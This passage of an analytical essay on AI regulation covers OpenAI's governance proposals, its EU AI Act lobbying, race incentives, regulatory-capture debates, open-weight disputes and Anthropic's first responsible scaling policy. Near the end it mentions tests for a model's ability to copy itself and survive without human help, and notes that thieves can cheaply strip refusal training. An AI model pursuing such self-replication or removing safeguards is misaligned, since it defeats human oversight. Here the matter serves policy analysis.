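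They first proposed coordination among the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbs existing efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. Such a cap is a partial slowdown, and in that respect it is stricter than anything Altman had offered the Senate. The three men gave no figure for the cap and did not explain how to measure growth in capability.

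The agency OpenAI proposed would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have international authority over any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this feasible. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might later require, and individual countries could follow. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave national governments to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

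The founders also wrote that the world needs the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, and called this an open research question. That weakens the proposal for an inspectorate, because inspectors can test for compliance with a safety standard only if somebody knows how to write one, and OpenAI was saying that nobody yet did. The authority would have to either refuse every system above the threshold until the research succeeded, which would be a moratorium, or approve systems under standards that might not work.

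The scheme would exempt models below "a significant capability threshold", which OpenAI wanted to keep free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The founders considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the same standards to weaker systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable position for someone whose main concern is human extinction. But it also exempted all of OpenAI's products, and it fits poorly with Altman's answer to Blumenthal less than a week earlier, when he called independent audits of the accuracy of current models "very important".

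Near the end, the founders explained why OpenAI was building the technology at all. They expected great benefits, and they believed it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. They argued that people would want it because the benefits were so large, that the cost of building it was falling each year, that the number of organisations trying was growing fast, and that it lay on the path technology was already following. Stopping it would take something like a worldwide surveillance system, and even that might fail, so they concluded that "we have to get it right."

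These reasons show that stopping would be difficult, but not that it would be risky, unless one adds a premise, for instance that careful developers would obey a ban and careless ones would not. Most of the difficulty also applies to OpenAI's own proposal, because an international inspectorate would have to find unlicensed training runs just as the enforcers of a ban would have to find illegal ones. Falling costs would make both jobs harder. If inspectors could hope to find unlicensed runs by tracking chips and electricity, there is some hope of enforcing a ban above the same threshold in the same way.

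A defender of the post could answer that a ban would meet more resistance than licensing. Under a licensing regime, a developer who wants to train a very large model has a reason to let inspectors in, because there is a legal way to proceed. Under a ban, the same developer would have to give up or hide, so a ban would probably need more policing. How much more depends on how often the licensing authority refuses applications. If it refused most applicants, as it might have to while safety remains an open research question, they would have the same motive to hide.

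The founders' argument also applies only to a permanent ban. Halting a few large training runs for six months, or until the proposed inspectorate starts work, would not require permanent worldwide surveillance. The founders concluded that development had to continue because a permanent ban would be difficult, although their own proposal to cap yearly growth shows that they knew of measures in between.

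### What OpenAI wanted from the EU

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, after first considering a softer approach. According to the introductory note in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, civil society's demands for binding duties and some companies' wish for legal certainty helped change its mind. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by use. "High-risk" uses would carry strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. This left open how to treat a general-purpose system such as GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, because a customer could use it to write a poem or to screen job applicants.

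*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, draws on documents that Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI, like other large technology companies, seemed afraid of overregulation, and that its staff "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

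Three months later, OpenAI sent the officials a seven-page white paper. It said that it supported the Act's goals and that AI needed oversight "beyond industry alone", but it feared that its general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk by default. The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers might put it to high-risk uses.

Some of OpenAI's objections were good. A draft from the member states' governments would have exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider" that people might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that this would reward providers for not looking for misuse, since those that studied it would find such reasons. It proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures".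 But OpenAI said it already did these things, so under its wording it could have known that customers were misusing GPT-3 in high-risk settings and remained exempt, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable.

A proposal in the European Parliament would have classified AI systems as high-risk if they generated text that a person could mistake for authentic human writing. GPT-3 was capable of this, so the whole model would have counted as high-risk whatever its customers used it for. OpenAI recommended dropping the clause and relying on a separate article about telling people when they are dealing with AI. It also wanted to update its systems for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment each time, and offered to withdraw any update that turned out to cause harm. Delaying a safety fix can do harm, so this request is hard to describe as an escape from regulation. The company also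 wanted exceptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job advertisement or exam questions for a teacher to review.

Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that use a model for a risky purpose, according to Perrigo. The US government made a similar argument to the EU in October 2022. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's warning that risk-management duties would be "very burdensome" for general-purpose providers and sometimes impossible, because providers may not know how customers use their systems.

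The text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 dropped the clause on human-seeming text and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it created a category of "foundation models" with a shorter list of duties: preventing illegal content, disclosing the use of copyrighted training material, and assessing risks. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of the company, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

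The dates complicate the charge that OpenAI asked for regulation in public while undermining it in private. The white paper is from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release and six months before the pause letter, so it cannot have been a response to either. OpenAI's spokesperson similarly told Perrigo that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then.

Altman's remarks in May 2023 are better evidence, because he made them the same week as the superintelligence post. On 24 May he told reporters that the current draft "would be overregulating", though he had heard that it was going to change. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) also quotes Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, who replied that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak,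 a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said that legislators would not let American companies blackmail them, according to The Decoder's *AI overregulation OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023). Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Decoder argued that he had only stated the obvious, and that the company would never have abandoned a market of more than 500 million people to Google. If so, the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done, but it shows that the company still considered the draft too strict in the week when it called for an international inspectorate.

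Parliament settled its final position on 13 March 2024, and the member states' governments agreed on 21 May. The law that the European Union (2024) published that July is closer to what OpenAI wanted in its rules on uses of AI than in its rules on models. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. A company that repurposes one for a high-risk use generally takes on the duties for that use, as Microsoft and Google had wanted. Systems that do not materially influence a decision can be exempt from the high-risk category.

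But every provider of a general-purpose model has duties, with some relief for open-source models. It must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. OpenAI's 2022 wording would have exempted it from all the rules for general-purpose providers, so Chander's verdict, which was about Parliament's 2023 text, does not quite fit the final law. The law is probably stricter than that wording because of ChatGPT, which made an exemption drafted with GPT-3 in mind harder to defend. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's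 popularity surprised EU legislators.

These rules are regulation in the weak sense. A developer needs no approval before it trains or releases a model, although the Commission can ask it to restrict or withdraw the model afterwards. Under the adopted timetable, the duties became binding in August 2025 and fines became possible from August 2026, with a further year for models already on the market when the duties began. In September 2026 OpenAI was telling its customers that it publishes training-content summaries "in accordance with our obligations" under the Act. It had not left Europe, and this part of the law had not required it to seek permission to train a larger model.

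### A race between two firms

All of this is consistent with good faith. Suppose two firms, A and B, are building more powerful models, and each can slow down or race. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B slows, firm A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. The same is true for B, so each firm gains one point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can fix it alone, because a firm that slows by itself falls from 2 to 1.

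A law can fix this by fining any firm that races. With a fine of 2 points, racing brings 2 instead of 4 against a slow rival and 0 instead of 2 against a fast one. Slowing down is now better in both cases, so each firm ends up with 3. Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect. Each firm therefore has a selfish reason to ask for a law that restricts it, and it isn't hypocritical to keep racing until the law takes effect. An executive in this position would plead for regulation while building the next model, much as Altman did.

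If the firms like the race, each gets 3 when both race and 2 when both slow, and the other numbers stay the same.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does (4 against 2, and 3 against 1), so an observer would see the same behaviour as before. These firms lose from a law that makes both slow down, but they may still ask for regulation. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that a worried public will force a halt on both, the race is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 to each. A mild licensing law that removes this threat but lowers each firm's payoff by 0.1 leaves them with 2.9, so they gain by asking for it, which is a simple case of the substitution claim.

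Firms that support regulation in general terms while continuing to race could fit either table. Only their response to a specific bill that would slow all competitors can show which one applies. Firms in the first table should accept a penalty large enough to work and ask for fewer exemptions, since a rival's loophole hurts them. Firms in the second should support the principle but try to weaken the details, through a higher threshold, a later date, or a duty to publish instead of a duty to obtain permission. Blumenthal described this pattern at the end of the hearing, saying that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules". He sensed that these witnesses were different, but he had no bill to test that against.

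The AI Act would have bound Google as much as OpenAI in the European market, so fear of a less scrupulous rival does not explain why OpenAI wanted its own systems out of the high-risk category. This counts slightly against the first table, but only slightly, because the high-risk rules dealt with the safety of particular uses and would not have capped the size of anyone's next model. A firm could want a binding slowdown in frontier development and still think that paperwork for GPT-3 was a waste of time.

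Altman's reply to Hawley is more telling. Asked about a six-month pause, he said that he saw no reason not to train the next model. A firm facing the incentives in the first table could easily have answered that it cannot stop alone but would gladly stop if the law stopped everyone. Hawley's question was partly about what OpenAI itself would do, so this single reply is limited evidence, but taken at face value it means that in May 2023 Altman did not think both firms would be better off slowing down. The first table might still describe how he expected to feel about later systems, and the proposed cap on yearly growth suggests that it did.

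The table also includes only two firms, leaving out others such as foreign developers, whom an American law would not cover. Altman said one danger of a new agency was that it might slow American industry while China moved faster. That is a reason to want an international authority, as OpenAI did, but also a convenient reason to resist a national law while waiting for one. The table also treats the firms as equals, though a firm that is ahead when everyone slows down stays ahead. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so it might have gained more from a slowdown than its rivals, which is the basis for the charge of entrenchment.

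### What there was to displace

Neither a ban nor a moratorium was a realistic option in Washington in May 2023. The senators dismissed the idea of a pause. Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and warned against "a flat stop sign". Cory Booker said that no body existed to enforce a pause and that "nobody's pausing", and even Marcus agreed that a pause was not realistic. Blumenthal suggested banning some extreme uses of AI, such as certain commercial invasions of privacy, but nobody on the committee proposed prohibiting the training of larger models. TribLive's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023) reported "no immediate sign" that Congress would even write sweeping new rules.

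Altman's request for licences therefore did not defeat a pause in the Senate; at most, it made a later one less likely. The developers might have talked senators out of a pause before the hearing, since Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting the committee privately and Booker also mentioned a conversation with Altman. There is no public record of what they said in those meetings. The senators' stated reasons against a pause, foreign competition and the lack of an enforcer, were so common that the senators hardly needed to hear them from OpenAI.

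The hearing also counts against the claim that regulation legitimises continued development. The United States had no law on frontier models yet, and the senators already assumed development would continue, so regulation cannot have made continuing look acceptable to them. The prospect of regulation may have made them more comfortable, though. Booker told Marcus that there was "no way to stop this moving forward" and immediately asked what an agency should do.

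In Brussels, the drafts included a stricter measure, though it was a form of regulation rather than a ban. OpenAI's public and private requests did differ in emphasis there. Altman toured capitals calling for global rules, while his company had asked officials to take its existing systems out of the toughest category. The stricter measure then failed and a milder one passed. This is a kind of substitution, and documents show that a developer wanted it. But Microsoft, Google and the US government were pushing for the same change, and OpenAI's influence on the result is impossible to measure.

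Congress did not create the licensing agency in 2023. OpenAI had told the Senate that it saw no reason to hold back its next model, and it remained free to train one without needing permission from authorities in the United States or Europe.

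## The compute threshold of 2023 and the charge that safety rules protect large firms

The first American rule for frontier models was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The reports were to cover the training, the company's measures against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. No model known at the time had used that much computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

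A company that filed its reports could train a model of any size, because the order gave officials no power to refuse. This reporting requirement was much weaker than the licensing Altman had asked the Senate for in May.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. According to Mehta (2026), Executive Order 14179 and a deregulatory action plan replaced it. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* is a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI. Mehta wants two federal bodies to receive reports of AI incidents, but notes that neither has the authority to demand them.

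The order drew more opposition than a reporting requirement would seem to warrant. Critics said such rules protect the largest developers from competition.

### The campaign against the order

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had argued together against the six-month pause in April. At the end of October, they criticised the companies asking for regulation. Ng told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. LeCun accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of trying to control the regulation of their industry.

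The accusation draws on a 1983 theory by the economist Bruce Yandle, who described how "bootleggers and Baptists" come to support the same law. Baptists make the moral case for closing liquor shops on Sundays, and bootleggers support the closures because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in a June 2023 essay. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win. The R Street Institute also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

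Yandle's theory explains why people support a law, but it does not show whether the law is good. Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even if it also enriches bootleggers. The comparison also fits AI poorly, because bootleggers profit from a prohibition by selling in secret. A company cannot easily hide a data centre full of chips, or sell a banned model to a bank. A developer with the bootlegger's motive would want a licence that its rivals cannot get. Andreessen's argument therefore counts against licensing much more than against a ban that applies to everyone.

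Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, hosted the campaign's broadest document, an open letter titled *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its 1,821 signatories included Ng, LeCun and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, but also critics of the industry such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. They defended open models, including *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse such models, but argued that proprietary models can be abused too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could lead to "concentrations of power in ways that hurt competition and innovation".

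The letter does not mention the executive order or any threshold, and its signatories said they disagreed among themselves about how to manage and release open models. The letter did not oppose regulation, and Mozilla told a Senate forum that binding rules should be part of the answer. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent a joint letter asking the White House and Congress for "great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models. The Commerce Department was then consulting on that question, as the order required, and in July 2024 it recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being.

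Others objected to the threshold itself. Platformer reported that they called it an arbitrary limit on the next generation of language models and suggested that the world would be poorer if governments had set similar limits on earlier technologies. But the order set a reporting threshold, not a limit. The critics could reasonably have argued that a future government might turn the threshold into a limit, since officials would already have a list of the companies above it.

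Many of the accusers had a commercial interest of their own. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, question the sincerity of companies that allege capture when it suits them, and cite LeCun and Andreessen as examples. The allegation could still be true, depending on how such a rule would affect competition.

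### How a rule can protect the firms it binds

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, above all keep new firms out. The common view had been that governments impose regulation to protect the public. As a rule, Stigler wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The law professor Gregory Dickinson quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future* and adds an explanation from another economist, Mancur Olson. The benefits of a bad rule go to a few firms, which will lobby hard for it, while the costs are spread over a public that barely notices them. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar a year and the money is split evenly among four companies, each company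 has $25 million a year to fight for, while each customer has little reason to write to a legislator.

People also use "capture" for something nearly opposite. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. Its staff had accepted gifts, and sometimes illegal payments, from the oil companies and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. Those companies profited from weak enforcement rather than from strict rules against newcomers, as Stigler's firms do. Wei and colleagues cover both cases by defining capture more broadly as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. They note that most people writing about AI mean only Stigler's version, with large firms supporting demanding rules such as licences.

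Stigler's version depends on a rule hurting small firms more than large ones. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how this can happen in 1983, and called it *raising rivals' costs*. A firm can gain from a cost it also has to pay if the cost hurts its competitors enough. Fixed compliance costs are a natural example, because a small firm has less revenue to cover them.

In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs each developer it covers $5 million a year, mostly in salaries for people who test models and write reports.

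| | Yearly revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $5 billion | $5 million (0.1%) | $5 million (0.1%) |
| Challenger | $50 million | $5 million (10%) | Nothing until it trains a model above the threshold |
| Start-up | $10 million | $5 million (50%) | Nothing |

With no threshold, the start-up loses half its revenue to compliance and probably closes. Suppose ten start-ups of this size close, with combined revenue of $100 million, and half of that revenue moves to the large developer. If the developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns $20 million more. After paying its own $5 million in compliance costs, it is $15 million better off than without the rule.

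If the threshold exempts the start-ups, they all stay in business. The large developer gains no customers from the rule and loses $5 million, so a firm that wanted protection from start-ups should oppose the exemption.

The challenger is harder to protect because it pays nothing now but would owe $5 million a year in compliance costs if it built the model it is considering, which would take it over the threshold. If the model would add $8 million a year to its profit before those costs, the challenger builds it and keeps $3 million. If the model would add only $4 million, the challenger would lose $1 million a year by building it, so it stays below the threshold and the large developer avoids a competitor. The exemption has moved the obstacle from the start of a company's growth to the point where it would begin to compete with the leaders.

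How much a compliance cost matters depends on what else a company must spend to cross the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (both round, illustrative figures), 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A compliance cost of $5 million adds less than 4 per cent to that bill, so a company that can fund the training run can also afford to comply. The order's reports would probably have cost less than $5 million anyway, because the order did not require an outside audit or a licence.

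But computation gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same run costs about $35 million after four years, and compliance adds 14 per cent to that. Dean Ball makes this point against any fixed threshold on models in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Today's frontier models soon become ordinary, so the threshold ends up covering smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

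Over time, a fixed threshold also misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Ball estimates that algorithms become around 400 per cent more efficient each year, so a developer can soon reach the same capability with much less computation. "Reasoning" models get much of their ability from training after the main run, and he adds that many thresholds written before they arrived would have missed them, even though they were plainly at the frontier. He proposes regulating frontier companies instead of individual models. Mehta would keep thresholds but allow them to change, and would scale duties to a developer's capability and reach so that small and open-source projects avoid heavy compliance.

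Open-weight developers can struggle to meet safety rules, often for reasons other than money. Ball notes that they usually cannot monitor how people use a model they have given away, and that anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards, often cheaply. A rule requiring monitoring or lasting safeguards could therefore be impossible for Meta to meet with an open model but easy for a start-up that keeps its model on its own servers. This difference between open and closed models fits the complaint in Mozilla's letter better than it fits the charge that safety rules protect large firms from small ones. The 2023 order required only reports, which an open developer could file as easily as a closed one.

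### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and then coded the transcripts.

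Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees described companies steering officials towards particular risks, presenting a race with China as a reason not to regulate, or publishing their own safety policies as a template for the law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in ten. Control of information, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, came up in nine, and the social or technical prestige of company executives in seven. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have the data, so critics who argue on those terms feel they are losing.

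The interviews are evidence against Ng and Andreessen's view of what industry influence leads to. Most of the experts feared that it would produce weak rules or none. They gave examples from the EU, where companies had tried to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI rules to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One sceptic, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry do not apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought that developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not commercialised their products successfully, an argument that is less convincing now.

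A former congressional staffer described something closer to Stigler's version. The staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. This fits Altman's requests to the Senate quite well.

The seventeen interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders believe, not of what lobbying achieved, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One of their two sources for this claim is Perrigo's article on OpenAI in Brussels, so the claim does not independently confirm that case.

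Companies might use public comments on proposed rules to overwhelm officials with technical material, a tactic known as *information capture*. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by using a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information on AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more law. Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments *alone* are probably not a means of information capture. A company with access to officials has less need to cite evidence in its comments, and private contact such as dinners is less well documented.

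The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* looked for 27 known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases. This count measures how often the articles described conduct that fits the patterns, not how often the conduct changed a rule. The researchers also chose events at which companies were bound to be lobbying.

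Other work is mainly argument. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, contends that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture and that few people have raised the alarm. The paper sets out the harms and injustices that captured rules could cause and criticises several proposed remedies. That potential is a reason to draft rules carefully, but it does not show that capture has occurred.

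*Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, takes its framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing a future one. Yew and Judge argue that safety evaluations can serve the second purpose when a company presents them both as rigorous enough for officials to rely on and as a science too young for legislation. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that the government should help them mature. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless or show that any official changed course because of them.

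In their account, the open-model firms that accused OpenAI of seeking favourable rules were also seeking them. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final law exempts open-source systems except for prohibited or high-risk uses. Meta calls its Llama models open source, which others dispute, and the label can put a model in a category with lighter duties.

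Scholars who agree that capture is a danger draw opposite conclusions. Dickinson wants lawmakers to do less. He thinks statutes written for one technology entrench the firms that help write them, and that the general law of negligence, contract and fraud can deal with AI as it dealt with the printing press and the elevator. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want governments to confront capitalist interests and bring technological infrastructure under democratic control. Dickinson's remedy is weak against the risks that worried the signatories of the pause letter, because courts mostly award compensation after the harm, which would be too late for a catastrophe. His objection to laws aimed at one technology would also apply to a ban on large training runs.

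### Whether the charge fits the order

A safety rule that favours large firms can still reduce risk. Certifying an aircraft costs enough to keep small manufacturers out of the market, but certification also stops unsafe aircraft from flying. Critics of a safety rule therefore have to show that the lost competition outweighs the added safety. Ng and LeCun could skip this step only because they thought the danger was imaginary. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would accept a good deal of market concentration to reduce it.

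The design of a rule affects both safety and which firms bear the burden. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model with a company that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both. In the model, a weak standard imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe, perhaps because the creator leaves the safety work to the specialist, who has to do it anyway. Suitable standards for both make the product safer and better than it would be without regulation. In Brussels, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had wanted rules that put the duties on customers. If the model is right, such rules could spare the largest firms while increasing the risk. The American order's threshold instead put the duty on the companies training the largest models.

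In the example above, the large developer gains $20 million in new profit if the start-ups close, so it should welcome a rule that costs it $5 million and fight one that costs it $30 million. Defenders of the developers are therefore only partly right when they argue, as they often do, that firms seeking protection would not oppose the rules once somebody drafted them. There was plenty of opposition to expensive bills over the next few years, but a firm can oppose an expensive bill and still want a cheap one. What firms say about exemptions is better evidence. Altman told the Senate that small companies and open-source developers should face lighter rules, which makes no sense as a plan to drive out start-ups. It could still be a plan to slow down challengers, but at 2023 prices a reporting duty would hardly have slowed a company able to pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

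The entrenchment claim is also weaker against a total ban than against regulation. A total ban would take the incumbents' products off the market along with everyone else's, so no developer could use it as protection. But a ban only on training above a threshold could protect the leader. Under the pause letter's proposal, OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4, and its rivals could have caught up with GPT-4 but not overtaken it. Someone who opposes safety rules because they preserve the ranking of companies should also worry about a pause, as LeCun and Ng did.

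Policymakers in Washington were not seriously considering a halt when Biden signed the order. The nearest stricter measure was licensing, which Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in a legislative framework that September, but Congress never voted on it. OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly called for licensing, while Meta's chief scientist defended open models. Platformer reported that most of the large American developers, including Meta, signed a non-binding agreement at a summit in Britain the week of the order to let governments test models before release. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the industry's trade associations generally lobbied in private against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

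The order may have taken some pressure off Congress to pass a licensing law, but nobody has shown that it did. After its revocation in January 2025, developers had neither the licence they had requested nor the reporting duty that critics had called a gift to them, and they went on training larger models. Any protection the order gave them ended early in the race. The revocation is also awkward for the claim that regulation legitimises continued development, since the federal government withdrew its main rule for frontier models and became more favourable to development.

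### Open-weight models in July 2026

The accusation returned in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the leading American ones. This time the Trump administration was considering banning or limiting the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), a hostile opinion piece on the technology site Techdirt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions against foreign developers who used *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and called it theft. Anthropic had complained to a Senate committee in June that the Chinese company Alibaba had distilled its models on a record scale.

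Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, organised an open letter defending open weights. Its signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and prevent the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after coverage of the letter had focused on their absence, but Anthropic did not.

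A ban of this kind would have protected the leading American developers much more than any compute threshold would, because it would have removed cheap or free competitors and left their own products on sale. If the entrenchment claim is right, the developers of closed models should have supported the ban, at least quietly. Two of the three publicly opposed it under public pressure, which is weak evidence of what they wanted beforehand. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accuses it of wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models good. He points out that it has never released an open-weight model.

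Anthropic's absence from the letter does not prove that it wanted protection. A company that fears misuse has reason to distrust any model whose safeguards anyone can remove, whether it is a cheap Chinese competitor or a free American one. But Anthropic's complaint about distillation concerned commercial harm as well as danger, and a ban would have addressed both. Nvidia was no more impartial, because it sells more chips when more companies train and run models. David Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear to capture its regulators is easier to believe about this dispute than about the 2023 order, because here the stricter measure would have restricted only Anthropic's rivals.

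## Responsible scaling policies: a conditional pause or permission to continue

On 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter would have ended, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It called this promise and its accompanying rules a *responsible scaling policy*. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computation or better algorithms. Neither Biden's executive order nor the EU's AI Act went as far, yet some of the strongest supporters of stopping AI development campaigned against the policy.

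The idea of responsible scaling policies came largely from METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines them as policies in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those measures improve. METR also wrote there that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

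### How the first policy worked

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels" (ASL), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
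| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time) | Security against opportunistic thieves, usage rules, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; no release until experts have tried and failed to get catastrophic help from the model |
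| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet written |

A model would reach ASL-3 if it made deliberate mass harm much easier than search engines and textbooks already do, with biological weapons as the first concern. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks that a program would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would test the model's underlying knowledge, because a thief could cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

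Testing takes time, so a model in training could become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic planned to test whenever *effective compute* had grown fourfold. This is roughly the computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance without improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model tested just before the warning point would reach almost two-thirds of the dangerous amount before its next test. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, since better tools can make a finished model more capable.

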